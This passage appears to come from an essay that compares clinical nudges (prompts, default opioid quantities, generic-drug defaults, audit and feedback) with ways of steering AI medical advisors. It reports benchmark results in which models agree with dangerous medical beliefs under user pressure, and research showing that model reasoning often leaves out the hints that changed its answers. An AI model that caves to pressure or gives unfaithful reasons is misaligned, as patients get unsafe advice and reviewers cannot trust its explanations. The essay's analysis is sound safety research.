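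Those doctors had probably learned that resistant infections were rarer than they had feared. The software rated more than 96% of pneumonia patients as low-risk, and fewer than 2% of these patients later tested positive for resistant bacteria. The doctors could have learned this from earlier prompts, the education or the feedback, and the trial does not show which. Gohil and colleagues argue, reasonably but from indirect evidence, that the prompts played a large part, because education and feedback usually take longer to change prescribing.

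Gohil and colleagues also suggest that the risk estimate in the patient's record reassured doctors who worried about being sued. If so, the record in INSPIRE protected doctors who followed the advice, whereas in the trial by Meeker and colleagues it exposed doctors who prescribed against the guidelines. But the software saved the estimates in both groups of hospitals, so they could have reassured only doctors who knew about them.

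### Alerts that clinicians ignore

INSPIRE did better than most systems of its kind. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) combined 122 trials, with 1.2 million patients, of on-screen tools that prompt doctors towards recommended care. On average, the tools raised the share of patients who received that care by 5.8 percentage points overall and by 4.4 points for prescribing (interval 2.6 to 6.2). In the typical control group, 39.4% of patients received the recommended care, so a typical tool would raise this to about 45%.

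Results varied widely around the average. A quarter of the trials reported gains of 10 points or more, and one reported a gain of 62. Kwan and colleagues looked for features that the successful tools shared. Tools that required a reason for rejecting the advice did 4.8 points better than tools that did not, which fits the result for accountable justification. However, the interval runs from 0.1 to 9.6, and the comparison is between different trials, so the tools may have differed in other ways too. When the reviewers considered the features together, requiring a reason was no longer a predictor of success. The only remaining predictors were treating children and starting from a low rate of recommended care, and they left most of the variation unexplained.

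Changes in what doctors did also had little visible effect on patients' health. In the 30 trials that reported how many patients reached a clinical target, such as a healthy blood pressure, the share rose by a median of 0.3 percentage points.

Clinicians ignore many of the alerts, which is one likely reason for the modest results. Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss alerts without much thought after seeing too many, especially when most turn out to be irrelevant. In *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022) reviewed how often clinicians took up such tools. They estimated overall uptake at 34.2%, as quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist. Only 12.4% of the otherwise eligible studies reported uptake, so the true figure could be quite different. Uptake was higher when the designers had checked that the patient data behind the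 advice were available and reliable, and when they had dealt with other obstacles to the change they wanted.

Kwan and colleagues found that only 17 of the 122 trials had considered alert fatigue. Those trials did 1.7 points better than the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. INSPIRE kept its prompts fairly rare by showing them only after a doctor had chosen an extended-spectrum drug for a low-risk patient, which happened for about a fifth of pneumonia patients in the prompt hospitals. Doctors still rejected the advice for seven of every eight patients, although some must have had good reasons that the software could not detect.

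### An instruction against sycophancy

The nearest equivalent for an AI advisor is a reminder in its instructions. MedPRESS, the medical test by Joy and Farhan, measured the effect of one such reminder. It contains 600 scripted conversations on 60 topics, split equally among demands for medication or treatment, care at home, and symptoms that need medical attention. Each conversation begins with a question that contains a dangerous belief, such as that it is safe to take two medicines that both contain paracetamol. The user then pushes back four times, in a different way each time. A physician checked the safe answer for every case.

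Twenty models completed every conversation under each of four sets of instructions, producing 48,000 conversations and 240,000 answers. Another model, Qwen3-32B, labelled each answer as safe, ambiguous or unsafe agreement. The table gives the average rate of unsafe agreement at each turn, which is one user message and the model's reply.

| Turn | What the user does | Unsafe agreement |
|---|---|---|
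| 1 | Asks a question that contains the false belief | 5.9% |
| 2 | Cites personal experience | 58.5% |
| 3 | Says that friends and family disagree with the model | 39.0% |
| 4 | Cites articles, videos or posts | 73.4% |
| 5 | Demands that the model agree | 75.7% |

At turn 3, 46.3% of answers were ambiguous, often because they mentioned a risk without clearly rejecting the belief, so the fall at that turn is not a real recovery. Overall, 86.8% of conversations contained at least one unsafe answer. In 18.3% of conversations, the model agreed at turn 2, stopped agreeing at turn 3 and agreed again in the last two turns.

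The large jump at turn 2 partly reflects strict marking. Joy and Farhan counted an answer as unsafe if it called the user's experience a valuable data point, even when it gave no dangerous advice. They also counted answers that combined a warning with practical help. Strict marking makes sense in a safety test because a user may act on the encouraging part of a mixed answer, but it means the 58.5% includes some replies whose only fault was being too polite. Two people labelled 100 of the conversations, all from MedGemma-27B, and largely agreed with the judge model.

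The order of the tactics explains little of the result. When Joy and Farhan shuffled the four tactics for six of the models, five still gave unsafe answers between 44.6% and 63.2% of the time. The sixth, GPT-5.4-Mini, did so 17.0% of the time. It also had the lowest rate of the 20 models in the main test, at 21.9%, while Gemma-3-4B had the highest, at 67.9%. The test included none of the leading models of late 2026, which may well do better.

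All four sets of instructions told the model to be an independent medical thinker who values honesty and clinical safety. Two of them added an explicit instruction against sycophancy, which told the model to ignore the user's further comments, opinions and corrections on the medical question, and to "trust your own medical knowledge and reasoning". The sets also differed in persona. Half of them told the model to answer as someone called Andrew, which made almost no difference by itself.

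Without the persona, the instruction against sycophancy cut unsafe agreement by about a quarter, from 58.0% to 43.9%. The share of conversations with at least one unsafe answer fell from 92.9% to 77.8%. The same models answered the same cases with and without the instruction, so this estimate avoids a problem in the prescribing trials, where clinicians in the control group also change their behaviour.

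However, about a third of the improvement came from evasive answers. Clearly safe answers rose by 9.3 points, from 25.4% to 34.7%, while ambiguous answers rose by 4.9 points. A patient who asks whether two paracetamol products are safe together and gets a vague answer may still take both.

The instruction's effect also varied widely between models. Joy and Farhan counted the turns before a model's first unsafe answer, from 0 if it failed at once to 5 if it never failed. In the conversations about medication, the instruction raised the average for Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, from 1.5 turns to 4.6. For the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, the average rose only from 2.0 to 2.1. A developer cannot assume that a reminder that works on one model will work on another.

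The wording of the instruction has a further weakness, because a model that ignores everything the user adds would also ignore a new symptom. MedPRESS could not detect this, since none of its users mentions a symptom that would make the dangerous belief correct, and the test therefore always rewards a model for keeping its original answer. INSPIRE's prompt avoided the problem by appearing only when the patient's own risk was low, and by leaving the doctor free to disagree. A better instruction would tell the model to disregard pressure but take new facts into account, which is roughly what worked best for Gemma in Guo and Cui's experiments.

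The trials and MedPRESS also differ in timing. In the trials, clinicians see the prompt after choosing a drug and before completing the order. MedPRESS gave the instruction once, at the start of the conversation, and by turn 5 the user had pushed back four times. Software would copy the clinical method more closely if it detected when a draft answer recommends an antibiotic, checked the patient's details, and inserted a reminder only if the drug seems unnecessary. MedPRESS did not test anything like this.

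Even that would miss what seems to have been the larger part of INSPIRE's effect, which came from doctors who chose differently before any prompt appeared. A doctor who sees the same advice for many patients may come to expect it. A model's weights do not change while people use it, so a reminder in one conversation does not carry over to the next. To produce similar learning, the developer would have to train the model on examples of good decisions.

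### Reasons from doctors and reasons from models

A request for a reason can work even if the doctor never writes one, because some doctors will decide that the prescription is not worth the trouble. It can also work when doctors are not honest about their motives. For example, a doctor who gave in to an insistent patient may write that the patient looked unwell.

A model can write a justification in seconds, and neither the effort nor the opinion of colleagues will deter it from giving bad advice. Asking for reasons could still help, because writing them could change the model's answer or help a reader catch a bad one.

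For the first of these, the order matters because a language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what comes before it. Reasoning can change the answer only if the model writes it before the answer. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out their working before they reply.

Joy and Farhan compared four models with more and less reasoning. More reasoning delayed the first unsafe answer by an average of 1.8 turns in GPT-OSS-20B, 0.4 in Qwen3-4B and 0.3 in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but made it come 0.4 turns sooner in Phi-4-Mini. Each model's result went in the same direction in all twelve combinations of instructions and type of conversation, so these differences are unlikely to be chance.

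These results may have causes other than the reasoning. The reasoning version of Phi-4-Mini is a separately trained model, and in all four comparisons the reasoning runs were allowed much longer outputs. Still, the results are a good reason for a developer to test a reasoning mode before relying on it. Extra reasoning gives a model more opportunity to detect that the user has offered no new evidence, but also to produce an excuse for agreeing.

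The second possibility requires the written reasons to be faithful, meaning that they reflect what led to the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

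Both models are several generations old, and newer ones may do better or worse. But the professor's opinion closely resembles a patient's claim that another doctor has already approved the antibiotic. An advisor influenced by that claim could write a page about the patient's symptoms without mentioning the claim. A reviewer reading those reasons would then see a careful medical argument and approve the prescription.

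Written reasons can still be useful when they contain claims that a reader can check. If an advisor recommends an antibiotic because the patient's fever has lasted five days, a person or another program can check the conversation for that fever, whether or not it drove the recommendation. If recommendations without a valid reason are blocked, asking for a reason also has some of the effect it has on doctors, with the check replacing the concern for reputation that may influence them.

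### Too many instructions

Models follow instructions less reliably as the number of instructions grows. This matters because a developer who finds that one reminder helps may want to add others for opioids, scans, sleeping pills and anything else that patients request too often, much as hospitals have done with alerts. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report that included a list of required keywords. With 500 keywords, the best model included 68% of them. Models also tended to follow instructions near the start of the list more often than later ones.

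Few system prompts contain 500 separate rules, and the strongest models coped well with shorter lists. But including a keyword is much simpler than making a medical judgement, and no user was arguing against it. A model instructed to refuse an antibiotic has to do so despite an insistent patient, while also following the rest of the system prompt.

The resemblance to alert fatigue is only partial. Clinicians become less attentive over weeks of irrelevant alerts and learn which ones they can safely dismiss. A model does not carry that experience from one conversation to the next, so the first patient of the day has no such effect on how it handles the thousandth. A month without alerts might restore clinicians' attention, but a pause would not help a model, because its difficulty comes from the number of instructions it has to follow at the same time.

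INSPIRE's software used dozens of facts about each patient, but the doctor saw a single recommendation, and only when it applied. An AI advisor could work in a similar way, with separate software that holds the full set of rules and adds only the relevant one to the model's input. This would keep the instructions short, but the advice would depend on how well the software recognises the situation. If a patient describes a cold as a sinus infection, for example, the software might never add the rule about colds.

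## Defaults: what happens when nobody chooses otherwise

Software for ordering drugs often fills in part of the order with a default value. When a doctor prescribes an opioid painkiller, for example, the software may enter 30 as the number of tablets, and the patient gets 30 unless the doctor changes it. A default doesn't interrupt the doctor, so it avoids the alert fatigue that weakens many prompts.

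Defaults come up in three places with AI advisors. An order form that a model fills in may have the same preselected number. The company behind a model decides how it behaves without other instructions. And a doctor may leave a model's recommendation unchanged, as other doctors leave the preselected 30.

### Why people keep what is already filled in

*Partitioning default effects* (2011) gives three reasons why people stay with a default. Keeping it takes no effort. It looks like a recommendation from whoever set it. It serves as a reference point, so people judge the alternatives by what they would gain or lose by switching. Earlier experiments had demonstrated the first two effects, and the paper's three experiments showed that the reference point can also play a major role.

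All three could affect the doctor with the opioid order. Leaving the 30 saves a few seconds, and the doctor may assume that 30 is what the hospital considers normal. Once 30 is the starting point, 20 looks like a cut, even to a doctor who would have typed 12 into an empty field.

*Default as advice?* tried to measure how much of a default's effect comes from the recommendation it implies. Its 1,076 participants made hypothetical choices about the investments and interest-rate risk of their Dutch pension funds. Preselecting an option raised the share who chose it by 19 to 28 percentage points, from a baseline of between 45% and 50%. When the researchers removed the implied advice, preselection still raised the share by 11 to 22 points, so the recommendation seems to explain only part of the effect.

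Defaults do not always work. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) cites a 2019 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled the results of earlier studies. It found that 98% of the variation in results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, and many of the studies found no effect or a negative one. *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, the researchers' article in Behavioral Scientist, reports only partial support for their expectation that a default would work better when its design drew on more of the three reasons defaults work. A hospital therefore can't predict from theory how much a particular default will change prescribing.

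### Default quantities of opioids

Juan Carlos Montoy and colleagues tested default quantities for opioid prescriptions at two California emergency departments in 2016 and 2017. They set the default for three common opioid products to 5, 10 or 15 tablets, or left the field blank, randomly assigning one setting to each four-week period, according to HCPLive's *Altering EHR Settings Reduces Amount of Prescribed Opioids* (2020). The 104 clinicians did not know about the study, so they had no reason to prescribe more carefully than usual.

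The clinicians wrote 4,320 prescriptions. For each extra tablet in the default, they prescribed 0.19 more tablets (interval 0.15 to 0.22). Lowering the default from 20 to 5 should therefore shrink the average prescription by:

15 × 0.19 = 2.85 tablets.

That almost exactly matches the difference of 2.9 tablets between those two settings in the data. However, *Opioid Rx Drop When Default EMR Settings Change* (George, 2020) reports that 20 was the old default at one of the hospitals, not one of the randomised settings. Adjusting for other factors reduced the estimate from 0.19 to 0.08 tablets (interval 0.04 to 0.12). At 0.08, the same change would save only 1.2 tablets from the pre-study average of 14.8.

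A default that is too low could leave patients in pain, and Montoy's team did not track this. In *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021) looked at what happened to patients after a default changed. They ran a cluster trial at all 36 primary care and emergency sites of a health system in the Bronx, with 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients. Half the sites received a default of 10 tablets for new opioid prescriptions, while the others kept their existing settings, which were 30 or blank for most products. The trial compared the six months before the change with the 18 months after it.

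| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer, new default | 38.3% | 54.1% | +15.8 points |
| Prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer, control | 28.4% | 36.0% | +7.6 points |
| Average tablets, new default | 32.2 | 25.3 | −6.9 |
| Average tablets, control | 45.1 | 34.7 | −10.4 |

The new default clearly led to more small prescriptions. The simple difference-in-differences is 8.2 percentage points, or 7.6 points (interval 6.1 to 9.2) after adjusting for differences between sites, prescribers and patients.

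The evidence that the default reduced the total quantity prescribed is weaker. Bachhuber and colleagues estimate a fall of 2.1 tablets per prescription (interval 0.9 to 3.3), but only after adjustment. The unadjusted average fell more at the control sites, both in tablets and as a percentage (23%, against 21% at the intervention sites). A few very large prescriptions probably dominate these averages, since the typical prescription in both groups was for 15 tablets or fewer.

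Over the next 30 days, patients at the sites with the new default were not clearly more likely to need another opioid prescription, and they made about as many visits to doctors and hospitals. However, the default raised repeat prescriptions by 4.8 percentage points more among patients on the more tightly controlled opioids, such as oxycodone, than among those on other opioids, and it raised emergency visits by 1.7 points more. This was one of several exploratory comparisons, so these differences may be due to chance, but they are what we would expect if 10 tablets were too few for patients in severe pain.

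Surgeons at Yale's hospitals changed their prescribing more. Psychiatric News (2018) reports on a study by Alexander Chiu and colleagues that covered the ten most common outpatient operations in the three months before and after the health system lowered its default opioid prescription from 30 pills to 12. The median prescription fell from 30 pills to 20. The study had no control group, and many doctors were cutting back on opioids anyway. But the old median was the same as the old default, which suggests that many surgeons had been accepting it. The new median was well above 12, so many surgeons must have overridden the new default.

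Some hospitals have removed the default altogether, so clinicians must type a number. *By Default* (Santistevan, Sharp and colleagues, 2018) studied a Wisconsin emergency department that removed a default of 20 tablets without telling its clinicians. The share of opioid prescriptions for exactly 20 tablets fell from 50% to 23%, and the median fell from 20 to 15. Opioid prescriptions per 1,000 patients also fell, by about 30%. Removing the default is unlikely to have caused that, so attitudes to opioids were probably changing at the same time and may also explain some of the fall in tablets per prescription.

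Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, found a similar overall change in Memphis, where the average prescription fell from 18.2 tablets to 15.4 after the emergency department removed a default of 20. Senior surgeons and all the emergency staff prescribed about five or six fewer tablets, while surgical trainees, nurse practitioners and physician assistants hardly changed. Lord and colleagues suggest that the old default may have shaped these clinicians' idea of a normal prescription, which they then typed in themselves. If so, a default can keep influencing prescribing after it is removed.

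### Defaults that raise a quantity

A default pulls prescriptions towards itself from both sides. Suppose that a share *s* of doctors always accept the default *D*, and the rest prescribe the quantity *c* that they would have chosen on a blank form. If the doctors who accept the default would otherwise have prescribed *c* too, the average prescription is:

(1 − *s*) × *c* + *s* × *D*

Compared with a blank form, the default changes the average by *s* × (*D* − *c*), where *s* is the share of prescriptions that follow the default, *D* is the default number of tablets, and *c* is the number the doctor would otherwise have prescribed. If a fifth of prescriptions follow a default of 10, patients who would have received 20 tablets get 2 fewer on average, and patients who would have received 5 get 1 more. In this simple model, raising the default by one tablet raises the average by *s*, so Montoy's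 estimates would mean that between one in twelve and one in five prescriptions follow the default.

Delgado, Shofer and colleagues (2018), in *Association between Electronic Medical Record Implementation of Default Opioid Prescription Quantities*, found that a default drew both larger and smaller prescriptions toward it. Two emergency departments in Philadelphia had required clinicians to type a quantity, until new software made 10 tablets the default for the most common opioid. Over 41 weeks and 3,264 prescriptions, the share of prescriptions for exactly 10 tablets rose from 20.6% to 43.3%. Prescriptions for 11 to 20 tablets became less common, as the hospitals would have wanted, but so did prescriptions for fewer than 10, which fell by 5 percentage points. The average did not change, because clinicians were already prescribing close to 10.

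The software also had a second default of 28 tablets, which appeared when a clinician searched the full drug database instead of the short list. The share of prescriptions for more than 20 tablets rose by 2.3 percentage points, and half of these were for exactly 28, up from 4%. Delgado and colleagues recommend that hospitals start from the lowest quantity their clinicians already prescribe. This would avoid raising anyone's prescription, although Bachhuber and colleagues' results for the stronger opioids show why a very low default also needs monitoring.

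Some defaults are meant to increase the quantity prescribed. Mehta, Fanaroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior*, studied a health system that made 90 days the default for statin prescriptions, because patients who collect their tablets less often are more likely to keep taking them. The share of statin prescriptions written for 90 days rose from 70.7% to 91.7%, which was 20.3 points more than the change for levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose default stayed the same. Black patients and patients in poorer areas had been less likely to get a 90-day supply. These gaps disappeared, and the gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic white patients narrowed from 19.9 points to 6.9. A default can make care fairer in this way because every patient's prescription starts at the same length.

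Using the same default for every patient can be dangerous when their needs differ. Sparnon (2013), in *Spotlight on electronic health record errors*, analysed reports of errors that Pennsylvania hospitals had submitted to a state safety agency. The figures and cases here come from Relias Media's *Default values in electronic health records pose patient safety and liability risks*. Of 324 errors involving defaults, 200 concerned the time of a dose and 71 its size. One patient needed treatment after a clinician accepted a default dose of muscle relaxant that was higher than the intended one. In another case, the software cancelled an antibiotic after a default period of 48 hours, and nobody noticed until the patient developed a fever two days later. Almost all the errors did no harm, and the reports can't show how common such errors are or how many others the same defaults prevented.

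### Generic drugs and the design of a default

Mitesh Patel and colleagues found the largest effect in this literature at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals and clinics. They studied two ways of encouraging doctors to prescribe generic drugs, which are cheaper equivalents of brand-name ones.

The first, in January 2012, changed the software's drug search to list only generic versions, so a doctor who wanted the brand had to click on another tab. *Using default options within the electronic health record to increase the prescribing* (2014) compares internal medicine clinics, which got the new list, with family medicine clinics, which did not. Generic prescribing rose by 5.4 percentage points more in the internal medicine clinics (interval 2.2 to 8.7). The estimate was 10.5 points for beta-blockers, a type of heart drug, and 4.0 for statins. For a group of stomach drugs it was 2.1,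 too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The second change, in November 2014, covered every specialty and added a checkbox labelled "dispense as written". *Generic medication prescription rates after health system-wide redesign of default options* (2016) reports that if the doctor left the box empty, the patient got the generic. Across drugs for ten common conditions, generic prescribing rose from 75% to 98%, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. This before-and-after comparison had no control group, but it is hard to explain an immediate 23-point jump by anything other than the software change.

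The second default probably worked better because doctors did not have to change what they did. With the shorter list, a doctor looking for a familiar brand name had to notice the generic and select it. With the checkbox, a doctor could order the brand out of habit, and the software would replace it with the generic unless the doctor used the checkbox to keep the brand.

Doctors overrode the defaults when they saw a reason to. They ticked the box for 22% of prescriptions for Synthroid, a brand of thyroid hormone that many doctors are reluctant to swap for the generic, but for only about 2% of prescriptions overall. Similarly, about 8% of the statin prescriptions in Mehta and colleagues' study were still for 30 days. A default that people never override would be worrying, because it might mean that nobody was checking it.

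Placing the preferred option at the top of a list is weaker still, because the doctor has to choose and nothing happens by default. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* examines why a trial that combined such a list with five other on-screen tools found no benefit. The tools were meant to stop doctors overtreating older people with diabetes, and a pilot in two clinics had raised adherence to the guideline by about 5 points.

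### When a model meets a default

An AI system that fills in forms for a doctor will also encounter preselected options. The basket game that Cherep and colleagues gave to eight models shows that these options can strongly affect a model.

The prizes are worth different numbers of points, and a player loses 2 points each time they uncover how many prizes of one type a basket holds. In half of the games, the player can first accept a default basket, the one with the most prizes in total. This default is sensible because it is worth the most when all prizes have the same value, but another basket may be better when one prize is worth far more than the rest. A player who declines the default plays the normal game and can still choose that basket later.

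The table shows how often players ended up with the default basket. The first column shows how often they chose the same basket when nobody had labelled it as the default.

| Player | No default | Default offered |
|---|---|---|
| People | 51% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33% | 99% |
| GPT-4o, o3-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku | Similar to people | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Similar to people | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | Similar to people | 89–91% |

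People were already close to the maximum, so the models could not exceed them by much. The last two models did not differ clearly from people. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached its result in an unusual way, always declining the default at first and then usually choosing the same basket anyway.

Accepting the default was a good strategy in this game. Choosing at random earned 150 points on average, and perfect play earned about 184. With no default, people earned 161 points and GPT-4o Mini earned 143, less than random choice would earn, because it spent so many points uncovering information. With the default, people earned 175 and GPT-4o Mini 180. Four of the models had the same average, 179.54 points, as would happen if they had all accepted the default every time.

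The outcome was worse when the suggested option was no better than the others. In another version of the game, the researchers picked one of six baskets at random and suggested that the player consider it. When the suggestion came at the start, people took it 37% of the time, while the models took it between 62% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) and 99% (Claude 3 Haiku) of the time. Without a suggestion, people and GPT-4o both earned about 171 points. With one, people's earnings barely changed, but GPT-4o's fell below 160.

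Some models took the suggestion less often when it came after they had already picked a basket. Gemini 1.5 Flash then took it 13% of the time and o3-Mini 15%, compared with 34% for people. Most of the other models still took it more often than people did. Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them examples of people's games, changed some of their choices but did not eliminate their sensitivity.

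In a third version, it cost players less to uncover the numbers for one type of prize. People used this offer less when the prize was worth little, but the models were more willing to use it then. Across all such games, though, most models started with the cheaper information less often than people did. The word "hypersensitive" in the paper's title therefore describes the models' response to defaults and early suggestions better than their response to nudges in general.

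Saved effort, one of the three reasons people keep defaults, is unlikely to explain much here, although declining the default could mean paying for information. An implied recommendation is a more likely cause. Cherep and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be one factor, but they did not test this, and newer models may respond differently.

The opioid trials can't show how strongly a default would affect a newer model, because the share of doctors who accept a default depends on things like habit and time pressure. But Montoy's method carries over well. A developer could give a model the same patient's notes many times, with the default quantity set to 5, 10, 15 or 30 tablets or left blank, and measure how much the recommended quantity rises for each extra tablet in the default. The developer could hold everything else about the case constant, which emergency departments can't do because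 they have to compare different patients in different weeks.

If the default has a large effect, the software could hide it until the model has given its own number. The results for late suggestions give some support for this approach, at least for certain models. Hospitals that leave the field blank make every doctor do a little more work, but the extra step is negligible for a model.

### When a company sets a model's default behaviour

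The company that makes a model has to decide how the model behaves when nobody gives it specific instructions, and which parts of that behaviour others may change. Some rules in OpenAI's Model Spec hold whatever a developer or user asks, such as the ban on sexual content involving minors. Other rules are defaults, such as the rule that the model should take an objective point of view unless someone asks it to argue for one side.

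Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, makes a similar distinction. It has a short list of hard constraints, such as never helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. Companies that build products on Claude can adjust much of its other behaviour, and in some cases users can too. For example, Claude may suggest professional help to a user who describes personal struggles, but the user can ask it to stop if there is no sign of danger.

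The evidence on generic drugs supports using both defaults and fixed rules. Doctors overrode the generic default about ten times as often for Synthroid as for drugs in general, and a fixed rule would have stopped them from using that judgement. A fixed rule makes more sense when there are almost no good exceptions, or when one wrong exception could be catastrophic.

The clinical studies also suggest that a model's default behaviour will apply in most conversations because few people will change it, though this is only a reasonable guess. The doctors in Philadelphia saw the checkbox on every order, while many users of an AI advisor will not know that a setting exists. These users may override defaults even less often than doctors do, but that would not mean they are content with them.

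One difference that weakens the comparison is who can override the default. In a clinic, the doctor can change the order but the patient can't. An AI advisor may have no doctor in between, so the person who wants the unneeded antibiotic may also be allowed to adjust the model's behaviour. If asking is enough to change a default, it offers no protection against a user who keeps asking. A company could let users adjust the advisor's tone and level of detail but not its standard for recommending an antibiotic.

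The other difference is that the prescribing software's default is more reliable. When a doctor leaves the box empty, the software substitutes the generic every time. A model's default behaviour is a tendency learned in training, and it can fail under pressure without anyone changing a setting, as it often did in SycoEval-EM. A company that calls a behaviour a default is therefore describing what it intends, and only testing can show how often the model behaves that way.

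### When the advice becomes the reader's default

The clinical evidence is most useful when a model advises a doctor because, as in the trials, a doctor completing an order accepts or changes the default. All three reasons for keeping a default can apply. Accepting the model's recommendation saves work, the recommendation is explicit, and any drug or dose the model names becomes the doctor's reference point.

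How strongly the advice acts as a default depends on the software around the model. If the advice is a paragraph of text, the doctor still has to write the order. This is closer to the list of alternatives that doctors saw in the trial by Meeker and colleagues, and the effect of that list was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If the model fills in the drug, dose and number of tablets, and the doctor only has to sign, the advice is a true default. The studies of generic drugs suggest that filling in the order will change far more orders than text will, whether the advice is good or bad.

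Doctors can still reject software's advice, as they usually did when INSPIRE's prompt appeared. But they had already chosen a different drug by then, so their own order was the default and the software's advice was the alternative. If a model drafts the order before the doctor has decided, the model's choice becomes the default.

A model's draft may also be harder to question than a fixed number. A doctor knows that a default of 10 tablets takes no account of the patient. A draft that mentions the patient's age, kidney function and last prescription looks like a considered judgement, and often it will be one. A good model can recommend 5 tablets for one patient and 20 for another, which avoids the main weakness of a single default, but its errors will come with the same patient details and look just as well considered.

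In 2026, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 72 physicians using ChatGPT-5.1, testing a nudge against over-reliance on its advice. We have to judge any such remedy by both the bad advice doctors accept and the good advice they reject, because a more sceptical doctor may reject more of both.

Some invented figures show how this can go wrong. Suppose that in 100 cases the model is right and the doctor would have been wrong in 15, and the reverse is true in 5. If doctors accept the model's advice in 80% of both groups, it corrects 12 decisions and spoils 4:

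(0.8 × 15) − (0.8 × 5) = 8 more correct decisions.

Now suppose that a warning cuts acceptance of the bad advice to 50% and of the good advice to 60%:

(0.6 × 15) − (0.5 × 5) = 6.5 more correct decisions.

The warning has reduced over-reliance and would look like a success in a study of only the cases with bad advice, but patients are worse off overall. The warning could easily leave patients better off if the model were less accurate or its errors were more dangerous than the doctor's.

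Hospitals could also have doctors enter their own choice before they see the model's. This would keep the model's answer from becoming the reference point, and it would record how often the advice changes a decision and in which direction. But it would lose most of the time a draft order saves, so it makes most sense for decisions where a wrong default could do serious harm, such as the dose of an opioid.

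## Feedback on past decisions

Audit and feedback gives clinicians a report on what they have prescribed over months or years, whereas prompts and defaults reach them while they are placing an order.

An AI advisor's decisions are even easier to audit, because a company can keep a full transcript of every conversation. But it is less obvious who should receive the report. A doctor who receives a report on last year's prescriptions remembers some of those patients and will see similar ones next week, whereas a model doesn't carry its past conversations in its weights.

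### The audit and feedback cycle

Schwartz, Shuldiner and colleagues (2024), in *Mailed feedback to primary care physicians on antibiotic prescribing*, posted letters to about 4,000 family doctors in Ontario, Canada, in January 2022. Their trial went through the five steps of the cycle:

1. Choose a measure. The letters gave each doctor's rate of antibiotic prescribing to patients aged 65 or over, and the share of those prescriptions that ran for more than seven days.
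2. Collect the decisions. The researchers took three years of prescriptions from the province's drug insurance records, which cover all patients in this age group.
3. Compare them with a standard. Each letter set the doctor's rate beside the median for Ontario's family doctors and beside the level that the lowest-prescribing quarter had met. The researchers presented the lower figure as an achievable target.
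4. Report the result. The letter came by post, with an identical copy a month later. Ontario's chief medical officer was one of three people who signed it.
5. Act. The letter included a table of recommended treatment lengths and advice on talking to patients, but the doctor had to do the rest.

Schwartz and colleagues wanted to reduce unnecessary antibiotics, which earlier research put at about a quarter of the total in Ontario. But insurance records don't reliably show whether a patient needed the drug, so the letters reported all antibiotics. A doctor could therefore score better on this measure by refusing an antibiotic to someone with pneumonia.

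### Average effects, and why two averages differ

The Cochrane review includes 292 studies, with evidence up to June 2020. Of these, 177 compared feedback with no feedback and counted how often clinicians followed the recommended practice, producing 558 results. The table gives the improvement in percentage points and as extra correct decisions per 1,000.

| | Percentage points | Per 1,000 decisions |
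|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.7 | 27 |
| Middle half of the results | 0.0 to 8.6 | 0 to 86 |
| Weighted mean | 6.2 | 62 |
| 95% interval for the mean | 4.1 to 8.2 | 41 to 82 |

The mean is more than twice the median, partly because a few very successful trials raise it. Suppose five trials report improvements of 0, 1, 3, 8 and 18 points. The median is 3, the middle value, and would still be 3 if the best trial had reported 50. The mean is 6, and the best trial accounts for more than half of it. Cochrane's mean also gives more weight to larger trials and adjusts for trials that reported several results, whereas the median counts every result once.

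A hospital that plans an ordinary feedback programme should probably expect a result closer to the median, because the mean depends on successes that the hospital may not repeat. At least a quarter of the results showed no improvement. Many programmes also included other measures, most often teaching, which may account for some of the benefit. Cochrane rated the evidence as moderately certain and judged 39% of the studies to be at high risk of bias.

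The reviewers then looked for features that the more successful programmes shared. Effects were larger when clinicians had more room to improve at the start, and when the feedback:

- covered the individual clinician's decisions and not those of a team
- compared the clinician with top performers or a benchmark
- involved a local colleague whom the clinician already knew
- included some discussion as well as written material
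- came with help in using it
- included a specific plan for improvement

These links are exploratory because they come from comparing different trials. A research team that can recruit a respected local colleague may also have more money or more willing clinicians. The analysis allowed for starting performance and the number of added measures, but not for differences like these. Programmes that repeated the feedback also had smaller effects, contrary to the reviewers' expectations.

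Trials that randomise clinicians to different versions of the feedback provide better evidence. Cochrane found that such trials support two of the ideas: comparing clinicians with their peers, and designing the report so that clinicians can spot and act on the most important cases.

### Feedback on antibiotics

*Audit and Feedback Interventions for Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, by Xu, Brown and colleagues, pooled 56 randomised trials published up to May 2024. It reports relative reductions, which look larger than the percentage points Cochrane uses.

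| Outcome | Trials | Relative reduction (95% interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All antibiotic prescriptions | 21 | 11% (5% to 16%) | Low |
| Unnecessary antibiotics | 16 | 23% (13% to 32%) | Moderate |
| Courses longer than seven days | 4 | 13% (6% to 19%) | Low |
| Broad-spectrum antibiotics | 17 | 17% (7% to 25%) | Low |

If a practice gives unnecessary antibiotics at 20% of visits for colds, a 23% relative reduction lowers the rate to 15.4%. That is 46 fewer prescriptions per 1,000 visits, which is between Cochrane's median and mean.

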